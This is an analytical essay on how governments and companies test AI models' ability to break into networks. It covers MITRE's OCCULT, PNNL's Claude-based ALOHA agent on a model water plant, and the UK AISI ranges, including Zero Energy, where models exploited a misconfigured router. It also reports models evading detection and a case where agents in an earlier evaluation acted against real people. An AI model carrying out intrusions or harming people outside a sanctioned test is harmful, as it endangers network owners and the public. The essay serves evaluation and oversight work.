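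OCCULT classifies each test by the attacker skill it covers (such as lateral movement or stealing credentials), the model's role and how much reasoning the test demands. The model can advise a human, work with existing attack software or act alone. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024) presented three tests built on this scheme.

The simplest test is a multiple-choice exam about a fictional attack, in which details such as user names and network addresses change between runs so that a model can't memorise the answers. On the 2024 version, the models averaged about 70%. A few months later, *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was the first to get over 90%. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* gives the score as 91.8%, against 85.2% for OpenAI's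 GPT-4o. Models did worst on questions about getting passwords by trying a few common ones on many accounts, or by cracking the encrypted tickets that Active Directory issues for its services.

An exam like this measures knowledge an intruder needs, but a model can answer the questions correctly and still get stuck on a real machine.

The next test uses BloodHound, a free program that maps the routes an attacker could take through an organisation's Active Directory accounts and permissions. MITRE generated an artificial set of accounts, gave each model twelve plain-English requests, such as finding the groups that contain the most valuable targets, and compared its answers with BloodHound's. Each model had three attempts per request. Cyber Security News reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B found 52.5% of the high-value targets. The test measures whether a model can replace BloodHound by reading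 some 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of raw data per request. A real attacker, human or AI, could run BloodHound instead, so a model that can't replace the tool may still be quite dangerous with it installed.

The third test comes closest to an intrusion. CyberLayer, MITRE's simulator, generates networks with different layouts, firewall rules, files, users and friendships between users. The attacker can choose from more than 60 actions based on real tools. One scenario has three invented government networks, and the attacker has no route to one of them. This makes it slightly more realistic than a typical CTF, where everything the attacker can see tends to have a purpose in the challenge.

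For the published comparison, MITRE used a small network with a sales department and a data centre. Each model had to move from one named machine to another without guidance, and MITRE ran the scenario fifteen times per model. According to Cyber Security News, Llama 3.1 70B needed 8 steps and left 32 traces that a defender might find, while Cohere's Command R+ needed 34 steps and left 200. GBHackers (2025) reports that an agent choosing actions at random took 130 steps.

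In CyberLayer, the random agent reached the next machine in 130 steps, presumably because it was picking from a list of ready-made actions. A program that typed random commands into a real Windows machine would practically never get that far. The comparison with the random agent shows that some models chose sensibly from the list, but it is little evidence of whether they could have come up with the actions themselves.

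In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an August 2025 report on the project, MITRE engineer Marissa Dotter said that the CyberLayer simulator was meant to be indistinguishable from a real terminal. The article calls it a digital twin of real-world networks, though that term usually means a model of one particular system, and CyberLayer invents its networks. MITRE's slides list one-to-one transfer to live environments only as an aim. Testing whether CyberLayer has achieved it would require running the same models on real machines and checking whether they ranked in the same order as in the simulator.

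OCCULT also bears on the argument about secret knowledge. MITRE works closely with defence and intelligence agencies, but the parts of OCCULT that it has described are public, such as ATT&CK, BloodHound and its own free attack software, Caldera. MITRE could hardly have described anything classified in a public talk, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. But it does show that an organisation with good access to the state found plenty to test without using secrets. By October 2026 the scores were mainly of historical interest, because the models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025.

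### Claude in a model water plant

The best evidence for the government side comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which the non-profit Battelle operates for the Department of Energy. PNNL is one of two national laboratories that manage the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a set of industrial test platforms belonging to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* lists four platforms, for a hydroelectric dam, water treatment, a seaport and wastewater. A photograph from PNNL (2024) shows that the dam is a scale model with a turbine, a spillway and ship locks.

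In summer 2025, PNNL's researchers let Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, attack the water-treatment platform. They were interested in adversary emulation, which means reproducing a known attack so defenders can check whether their protections would stop it. This normally takes a lot of work, because somebody has to turn a victim's report, which may be a few pages of text, back into working commands.

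The researchers built an agent around Claude and called it ALOHA. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A defender types in a description of the attack and asks ALOHA to recreate it.
2. ALOHA works out the steps and carries them out with the help of Caldera, MITRE's attack software.
3. If a step fails, ALOHA writes its own fix.
4. ALOHA runs the finished attack against the target in an isolated environment, the defenders improve their protections, and the cycle starts again.

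On the water plant, ALOHA reconstructed an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. PNNL estimates that this would usually have taken weeks. One incident suggests that Claude did more than follow a script. The researchers had given it a tool for bypassing User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for permission before a program makes important changes. The tool sometimes failed, and Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that after one failure, Claude switched to a different known method and continued.

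These results are impressive for a 2025 model, but they don't show whether an AI system can break into a water plant, because Claude started with a description of the attack and ready-made tools and didn't have to find a route by itself. The comparison with weeks of human work is an estimate, as ALOHA wasn't timed against a team of experts. Neither PNNL nor Anthropic gives the number of runs or the share that succeeded. Anthropic describes the three hours as the time to reconstruct the attack, while PNNL writes of defending against it.

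Anthropic comes close to arguing that only governments can build realistic target networks. It credits PNNL with "more realistic testing environments than would have been available to an AI company", and adds that neither side could have done the experiment alone. The claim is believable, even though Anthropic had a reason to be gracious to its partner. A software company doesn't normally own a water-treatment platform, and CISA had already paid for one.

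However, PNNL contributed equipment and expertise that a company can buy, and Anthropic doesn't mention any secret information about water plants. The experiment is good evidence that a government had the better test plant in 2025, but not that only a government could have one.

It is also unclear how much the plant's details mattered. Tina Ellis, a PNNL security analyst who had trained on the water-treatment exercises, said attackers would use the same techniques and tools against her own laboratory, although the infrastructure would differ. If she is right, testers could use a good office network to learn much of what the water plant shows about an intruder's early steps. The special equipment matters later, when the intruder tries to change what the pumps do.

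PNNL hopes to release ALOHA as open-source software eventually, according to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Other laboratories could then try it on their own plants, which would be the most direct way to learn how much of the result was specific to CISA's platform.

### Executive Order 14409

The newest government test is also the least visible. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting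 the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and other officials.

A separate part of the order is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. But the government can still assess a model whose developer doesn't take part. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that developers can decline the program but not the label.

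Officials are to share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define that phrase, and an assessment could range from a single word to a full record of the attack. Nothing requires the agencies to show anyone the test itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress in July, noted that the order also left unclear which organisations should do the technical work of developing the benchmarks and with what resources.

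Little has become public since the 1 August deadline. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House also told leading developers that month that the programme would exclude models whose weights anyone can download. The NSA can test such models without permission once they are released, but the exclusion means the programme won't give it access to them beforehand.

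On 27 August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba spoke about the programme at an event in Maryland. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that he did not name the participating companies. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, he described continuing talks with developers but did not confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model. He also did not indicate whether the early-access arrangement was fully running.

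The public record does not show whether the benchmarking process uses a target network, and the order never mentions a cyber range. "Benchmarking" could mean a set of questions, a collection of CTFs, a search for flaws in real software, a full range or some mixture. The NSA has better access than almost anyone to classified networks and to the National Cyber Range's secure rooms, so it could run the most realistic tests in the world, but it could also be using a secret version of MITRE's multiple-choice exam. The order therefore does not show that governments have superior test networks.

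### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. Once a test is public, its solutions tend to end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. If the target resembles a real classified network, publishing it would help anyone trying to break into the real one. The test may also contain unpublished vulnerabilities, or methods that an intelligence agency learned by spying. A detailed account of a successful AI attack could also help others repeat it.

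These reasons don't all justify the same amount of secrecy. Testers need to hide the particular network used in a test to prevent memorisation, but they don't need to hide how they built it. CyberLayer shows how this might work, since a generator can produce a new network for each run while its general design stays public. An agency could also publish how many machines the target had, whether anybody was defending it, what information the model was given at the start and how many times it succeeded, without publishing addresses or passwords.

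Without such details, outsiders can't interpret the scores, let alone judge how realistic the target is. If MITRE had announced only that Llama 3.1 70B could move through a simulated company's network in 8 steps, the result would have sounded alarming, and nobody could have compared it with the random agent's result.

Errors are the most serious problem. A weaker model than Claude might have given up when PNNL's unreliable tool failed, and the testers might have concluded that the model couldn't carry out the attack, even though their tool was at fault. In a secret test, the developer might never learn why its model failed, although its engineers would be well placed to spot the mistake.

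Such an error could matter in either direction. If a model scores too high, it gets a label that its developer can't effectively dispute. The label has few automatic consequences under the order, but the administration can take stronger measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A score that is too low is arguably worse, because officials may then skip the early review of a dangerous system, and no one outside the government, especially the developer, would have a reason to complain.

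The Aurora test shows how secrecy can hurt defenders. A video of the smoking generator reached the public in September 2007, but the government restricted the technical details for years. Some control-system engineers, including the consultant Joe Weiss, complained that this kept the information from people who needed it to protect their equipment. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security released more than 800 pages about the test, apparently by mistake, in response to a request for records on an unrelated hacking campaign called Operation Aurora.

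The order allows the agencies to share assessments with researchers, so they could let a few independent specialists with security clearances inspect the test, rerun part of it and publish a short opinion on whether officials are interpreting the scores correctly. This would be better because, although the public would still have to take the results on trust, it would no longer have to rely only on the agency that built the test.

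## Experiments on networks that the UK commissioned from industry

The UK has published much more about its tests of AI intruders than the US has about its classified benchmarking. AISI names its ranges, reports how many runs succeeded and admits to mistakes in the set-up. Its work is therefore a good public case for checking whether building a realistic target requires knowledge that only a state has. AISI is a government body, but much of its expertise in building ranges came from SpecterOps, a US security company.

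### Who did what

AISI decided what to measure. In early 2025 Ghanem described how it was moving from adapted public CTFs to its own ranges, shaped by its modelling of the risks from AI. AISI also ran the tests, using models with their cyber safeguards disabled, including one, GPT-6.2 Astra, that it tested before release. An outside company without that kind of access couldn't have repeated the experiments, however good its network was. This advantage comes from agreements with AI developers, not from knowing how to build networks.

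SpecterOps helped design and build the ranges. In the company's sales sheet, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks SpecterOps for its "expertise in designing and building" the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps chose that quotation for its own advertising, but independent reporting supports it. Help Net Security's detailed coverage of AISI's technical report on Zero Energy also says that AISI built that range with SpecterOps' help.

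Accounts of what the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did are less consistent. According to Help Net Security, it helped review Zero Energy's security architecture. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a series of harder ranges built "in consultation with" the NCSC. The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének, hogy megoldja az eddigi legnehezebb brit* (2026) says the NCSC approved the test, while the Romanian CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* says the agency collaborated on the design. Help Net Security's description is the most specific and probably the most accurate.

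The public accounts of Zero Energy mention no classified information, and the protections they list are ones that a large company could buy or switch on. The range also represents a fictional company, so its builders did not have a secret real network to copy. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, so its reviewers may know classified details of how foreign services break into networks, and they could have used those details without saying so.

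If any confidential knowledge shaped these ranges, it was probably what SpecterOps had learned from its clients' networks. Contracts presumably protect that knowledge, but it isn't a state secret. A British government body went to an American company for help, which also fits Ghanem's complaint that people who can build realistic ranges are hard to find.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with a planted 32-step attack path that runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the path.

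In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successful attempts reached step 32, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway.

A long chain exaggerates small differences in skill. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps were equally hard and that success at one did not affect success at the next. A model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would then finish the chain about 30% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). Raising the rate per step to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. Models can therefore go from never finishing a range to usually finishing it without getting dramatically better at single steps.

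The result also depended on how much computing AISI allowed. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI expected more tokens to produce better scores.

AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The Last Ones had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models from one another. It planned harder ones, including some with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. A private builder could have added all of these defences, since companies sell monitoring software and the services of people who respond to its warnings.

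Other models soon finished the range too. An early report from the news site gentic.news said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which relays AISI's figures from May 2026, puts the number at 3. A version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the increase from three completions to six reflects a real improvement. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least that large would still turn up about a quarter of the time. The newer version's results on AISI's industrial range are better evidence that it had improved.

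### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is an industrial range that includes office computers and control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

To finish, the model had to get through the office section and then the industrial one, so the three completions are at least some evidence about attacks on control systems. They complement the American experiment on the model water plant, where Claude started with a description of the attack, because AISI's test required the model to work out for itself how to get through a complete scenario.

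The more accurately Cooling Tower imitates a plant's equipment and physical process, the better its results apply to a working plant. A model may complete an attack in a simulation because the builders left out a safety device that a real plant would have. The owner of a similar plant could check for such gaps just as well as a government could.

### Zero Energy

AISI intended its next big test to be much harder. It spent five months designing and building the test network, Zero Energy, and making it secure enough to use. Some of that time therefore went on containing the models rather than making the network realistic.

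The three Active Directory forests cover the fictional company's corporate, management and research systems. The network has an administrators' workstation, automated protection on each machine and single sign-on (one login for many services). It also signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Signing lets a computer detect altered or forged messages.

Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security-testing tools. The model could reach the network but had no login for any of the company's accounts. Its task was to recover the NT password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores, and an attacker can often use it to log in without working out the password.

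The hash makes Zero Energy as easy to grade as a CTF. It would also give an attacker administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems, whereas a CTF's hidden string is usually useful only as proof of success.

AISI gave the models the objective but no hints. The models had no internet access, and AISI monitored them separately to keep them within the test. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the hash in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra recovered it in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never succeeded.

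GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but that was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to a typical attempt.

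At those prices, a dozen runs cost roughly $2,000, probably far less than five months of specialists' work. The finished network was evidently easy to copy, too. According to the technology site Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Those four days contain at most 96 hours, but twelve runs with that median and fastest time must total at least 120, so AISI must have run more than one copy of the network at once.

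AISI reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They also combined what they had learned on different systems. They used knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The wrong forecast is a reason to distrust builders' estimates of how hard their networks are. Builders can only judge the routes they have thought of, and without a planted attack path, they may not have thought of the one a model will take. Diario TI repeats another site's claim that the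 NCSC's design review found no complete route to the objective. If that's right, the reviewers missed something too, although a design review can't catch a mistake made later, when the machines are set up.

Leaving out the planted path also makes it harder to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded or never got started. On The Last Ones, AISI could count how many of the 32 steps a failed run had completed, but a range with no intended route has no such list of steps.

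The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Zero Energy is a hardened target in many respects, and the models found their own strategies. It is more doubtful that they carried out an attack from start to finish, because the range contained an error.

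### What was missing, and why

The error was in a router and let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to take over the company's outward-facing servers first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", a term testers use when they give an attacker a place inside the network and study only what happens next.

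This happened because somebody misconfigured the router and AISI didn't catch the error in its own review, not because of secrecy. The results are weak evidence about breaking into a company from outside, but they still show something about what the models can do once inside, since the models had no credentials and most of the internal protections were working. Real companies also misconfigure routers. AISI plans to isolate the network properly in the next version and to test one starting position outside it and one inside.

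The builders also turned off some of Windows' strongest protections. Virtualization-based security uses a computer's processor to wall off a small area of memory from the rest of the operating system. Credential Guard, part of this system, keeps login secrets there so that an intruder who takes over the machine can't easily copy them. The builders turned these protections off because Zero Energy's Windows computers were themselves virtual machines, so the protections would have needed one layer of virtualisation inside another, which worked badly.

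That was an engineering problem, and buying physical computers would probably have solved it, but the range would then have been harder to copy and reset. It's difficult to say how much the absence of Credential Guard helped the models. Credential Guard doesn't protect the account database on a domain controller, the server that holds the hash they were looking for, but it might have stopped them from collecting other credentials along the way. To find out, AISI could run the same models on a version of the range with Credential Guard switched on.

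The software was also slightly out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The systems had only patches from before September, so a flaw that Microsoft fixed in September or later might still have been open. When a range takes months to build, its builders have to stop updating it at some point if they want every model to face the same network. Many real companies are at least two months behind on patches, so this may not have made the network less realistic.

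The most important omission was the security operations centre. Automated software guarded individual machines, but nobody, human or AI, was investigating warnings or shutting the intruder out. At the median times, the 23 successful runs would amount to about 650 hours of attacks, so paying analysts to watch them all would be expensive. The analysts would also learn from each attack, so later runs would face a better defence than earlier ones unless AISI kept replacing the team.

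None of this requires secret information, and both governments and security companies employ people who could do it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that attacks of this kind would be detectable, but detection helps only if the defenders react in time. They would have almost two days to react to a typical GPT-6 Astra run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could start and finish overnight.

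Zero Energy also had no cloud services. AISI called this unusual, since most organisations now rely on outside providers for logins and security tools. Commercial secrecy may be part of the reason. A provider such as Microsoft doesn't publish the software that runs its login service, so a range builder can't install an exact copy. Connecting the range to the real service would mean putting an AI attacker online and getting the provider's permission. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened its controls on internet access after agents in an earlier cyber evaluation had acted against real people. AISI kept the internet off for every run on Zero Energy. The cloud provider would be best placed to add the missing services to a range.

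The range had no real users either. AISI could hardly have filled a test network with a company's real emails and files, because they would contain private information about its staff and customers. It could have paid people to play the employees, or written programs to imitate them, but both take a lot of work. Legacy clutter also takes a lot of work to create, because someone would have to invent years of abandoned projects and staff departures, then add the accounts and servers they would have left behind. The lack of users and clutter may have made the models' task harder.

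The network was also small, and recovering one hash is a narrow objective. A spy would still have to find the valuable research and get it out, and a criminal might want to shut the company down. Budget is the most likely reason for the network's size, and the objective makes sense because it is easy to grade.

Classified information would not have filled any of these gaps, which is useful evidence against the strong form of the argument. But AISI chose to imitate an ordinary research company, where state secrets matter least. If it had tried to copy an intelligence agency's network, secrecy might have hindered the builders from the start.

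### Whether real networks are weaker

Despite these gaps, the NCSC thinks Zero Energy's network is probably better protected than many real company networks. It had protections that many companies have never switched on, but nobody was watching for intruders, as someone might be even at a badly configured company.

Haigh added that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps" likely, compromise some UK company networks on their own, based on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

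His reasoning is plausible, because a model that can get through strong technical controls should usually manage weaker ones. But it might still fail in a messier network if someone notices its first login.

The government's knowledge was probably most useful for comparing the test network with the country's real ones. The NCSC has some basis for this comparison because it deals with many organisations, including victims of attacks. AI developers mostly lack that experience, but SpecterOps tests many companies' networks and incident-response firms see how their clients' networks were configured, so these firms could also make the comparison. Haigh didn't say what share of companies he had in mind. An anonymised count of how many networks have each of Zero Energy's protections would be more useful than a general statement that many networks are weaker.

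The Jakarta Post quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI means that the models are probably more capable than the test revealed, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve its performance. The models might still succeed less often against a real company, since success also depends on the company's defences. In the test, the models had more internal access than AISI intended and faced no security team, and AISI had removed the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do.

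### Many runs on one network

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs could still sometimes fail, even on the same network. If the runs are independent and the model's true success rate on that network is p, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹². This chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 74%, which is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Very roughly, any success rate from 74% to 100% is compatible with the result.

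The same method gives these intervals for the main results on all three ranges:

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
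| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval to 62%, but that would probably be unfair because the infrastructure failed, not the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of twelve attempts, the upper end of its interval would be 26%, but if it made only three, its success rate could still be as high as 71%.

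These intervals describe what would happen if AISI ran the same model on the same range again. They don't describe how often the model would succeed on other networks, because every run on Zero Energy had the same router error, the same missing patches and the same choices by the builders. If one of those choices made the network unusually easy or hard for AI models, it would have affected all twelve runs.

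As an extreme example, suppose a model can always break into half of all company networks and never into the other half. A tester picks one network at random and runs the model on it twelve times. There is a 50% chance that all twelve runs succeed, and the tester may then believe that the model can break into nearly anything. Otherwise, all twelve fail and the model looks harmless. More runs on the same network wouldn't correct either mistake.

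There is a standard formula for this. Suppose that a tester picks m networks at random and runs the model n times on each, then averages the results to estimate the success rate across all networks of that kind. The variance of the estimate, a measure of how far it is likely to be off, is

B/m + W/(mn)

B measures how much the model's success rate differs between networks, and W measures how much results vary by chance between runs on the same network. More runs shrink only the second term, so with a single network (m = 1), the first term stays at its full size.

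If Zero Energy were a random sample of networks, one broken network out of one would give a 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the share of networks that can be broken, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. The result supports even less than that, because AISI built the network to be difficult rather than picking it at random. Saying more about real companies requires an argument like Haigh's about how Zero Energy compares with them.

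Building more networks would be the quickest way to improve the evidence. If a model broke into all six of six randomly chosen networks, with one attempt at each, the lower end of the interval would be 54%, enough to suggest that it could break into most networks of that type. Breaking into twelve out of twelve would raise the lower end to 74%, the same as for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, but the figure would then apply to networks in general.

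At five months each, six networks would take one team two and a half years, and the models would have changed several times by then. Varying a finished range would be faster. AISI could rearrange the accounts, swap some of the software or fix the router, and see whether the models still succeed. The variants would be too similar to count as six independent networks, but they would show whether the result depended on one chance feature of the original design. AISI's plan for separate starting positions inside and outside the network is a small step toward this kind of variation.

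## Commercial test networks and real-system targets

Testers who need more than one network can also turn to private companies. Some sell imitation networks based on their experience of real ones. Others have models attack real products, such as phones and databases, in a laboratory.

### Scenarios from clients' networks

SpecterOps offers AI developers and governments dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds others to order. Its consultants break into clients' networks with permission, and the scenarios reuse routes that worked, which the company calls its "greatest hits". Customers can run several copies of a range at once and compare a model's results with how often people finish the same scenario.

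Consultants who test networks for a living probably know more than most officials about how ordinary companies misconfigure theirs. But their scenarios are a biased sample, because they come from networks where the consultants found a way in, and each has a known route to the objective. A model that finished 90% of them could not necessarily break into 90% of companies. The scenarios are better suited to comparing models with one another or with people.

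SpecterOps' sales page is evidence of what the company sells, but not of how closely a scenario resembles the network that inspired it. The page also describes long chains of attack steps as an area where current models struggle. That is out of date, because several models have now finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range.

### Attack trees built from past incidents

Irregular bases CyScenarioBench, which it announced in December 2025, on real intrusions. It works out what the attackers in an incident decided and what constrained them, and turns this into an attack tree. It then builds a new network in which a model faces similar decisions.

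An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches for the ways of reaching it. Suppose the goal is to copy a payroll database. One branch might be to steal the database administrator's password, and another to trick someone in the finance department into exporting the file. The tree also lists each step's preconditions. Logging in to the database, for example, requires both the password and control of a machine that the firewall allows to contact the database. If a model gets the password and then keeps trying to log in from the wrong machine, testers can see which precondition it missed and whether it recovers.

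Irregular tests models on single steps, on one branch of a tree, and on whole campaigns with several possible routes. It records errors such as a model choosing a dead-end branch or acting as if it had access it never gained.

As described, these networks have several features that AISI left out of Zero Energy. Some have simulated employees, who vary in how suspicious they are and may fall for a deceptive message. Monitoring tools react to what the attacker does. The builders add legacy systems and inconsistent security settings, and in some scenarios the model has to extract a password from a meeting recording. Irregular doesn't mention using any classified information to build the networks.

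But a tree contains only the routes its builders thought of. A model may get in some other way, as the Astra models did through Zero Energy's misconfigured router, and then scoring its decisions against the tree makes little sense. Irregular also acknowledges that a simulation can't perfectly reproduce the complexity, defences and human behaviour of a working network.

Outsiders can't check how close it gets, because Irregular keeps the scenarios private to prevent memorisation. Private companies therefore share some of governments' secrecy problems. Irregular has at least published its method, but not the size of its networks or a complete example tree.

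Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test done with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, its average on those nine was about 66%, so it often failed on networks it could break into. Irregular doesn't say how many attempts the model made at each scenario. Still, if the ten scenarios are as varied as Irregular claims, results on them are better evidence of general skill than a dozen runs on Zero Energy.

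Irregular also tested narrower skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate at evading detection was only 52%, barely above the older model's 51%. Most of the striking results on ranges come from networks where nobody was watching, so they depend little on evasion, the skill that improved least.

### Ranges on the customer's premises

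Some owners can't send details of their networks to a company like Irregular. SimSpace's *The Air-Gap Dilemma* is aimed at operators of nuclear plants, waterworks, power grids and defence sites, which often keep their control systems disconnected from the internet (an "air gap"). It warns them against uploading their network plans to any cloud service and offers to install a range on their own servers instead. Customers can choose from four levels of realism:

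- free software that imitates industrial equipment, for basic training;
- commercial virtual versions, which manufacturers use to test a set-up before installing it on physical devices;
- small physical kits, such as a miniature hydroelectric plant;
- real hardware from the customer's own site, connected to the range.

The last level matters because software can imitate a controller's messages without reproducing its exact timing or firmware faults. SimSpace's example is Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme through their Siemens controllers. The centrifuges broke while operators saw normal readings.

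This offer seriously weakens the claim that only states can copy infrastructure. A utility can buy a spare controller and build the range on its own premises without sending its drawings off site. But a sales page doesn't show that any customer has built a faithful copy this way, and SimSpace gives no results from AI intrusion tests. Most such ranges would presumably use hardware in the loop rather than a full physical replica.

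However, an air gap makes it harder to test the best AI models. Closed models normally run on servers that their developers control, so they can't be tested on a disconnected range unless the developer installs a copy on site. Developers have agreed to support testing in classified government environments, but a water company is unlikely to get the same support. This again gives states an advantage in access, rather than knowledge, over private owners.

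The water company could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and might not lose much by doing so. Vals AI tested models on two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report. In the first scenario, the models had to get into a company through its public website, and in the second, they had to break into one company and use it to reach another.

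A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek completed 73%. The gap was wider in the second scenario, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. But an attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model. Utilities also have good reason to test against open-weight models, since criminals can run them without a developer watching.

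SimSpace lists governments and militaries among its customers, alongside companies and universities. Two other sellers, Hack The Box and Cloud Range, come from the training market that Ghanem found unsuitable for AISI's purposes. Hack The Box is best known for vulnerable machines that people break into for practice, and it also sells larger labs modelled on company networks. Solutions to many of its older machines are public, so a model's training data may include them. Cloud Range sells live exercises in which a customer's security team defends a simulated network. Most AI tests lack a live defence like this, which companies were selling well before anyone needed it for AI.

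### Attacking real products

Testers can avoid errors in copying a system by using the system itself. Irregular began doing this partly by accident. In December 2025 it reported that while it was making its tests more like production environments, they had started to reveal real bugs, including three zero-days in the programs Soft Serve and QuickJS.

In June 2026 it released a benchmark that does this deliberately. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the targets include physical phones, routers, databases such as PostgreSQL, and common programs for processing images and video. Each challenge specifies three things:

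- The environment is the system under attack, including its settings and installed software.
- The objective is what the model must achieve, such as reading a phone's messages.
- The configuration is the model's starting position, including its access, tools, information and budget.

For example, a model might control an app that has no special permissions on a phone and have to steal a file from the Downloads folder. Models have looked for a system component that is allowed to read the file and might be tricked into handing it over. In another challenge, models could reach the phone only by text message, and one tried to use a message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

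Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and doesn't tell the model where to look. Success still usually means recovering a hidden string, as in a CTF, but nobody has prepared a route to it. Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known flaw, and Irregular labels these separately because they test whether a model can exploit a flaw rather than discover one.

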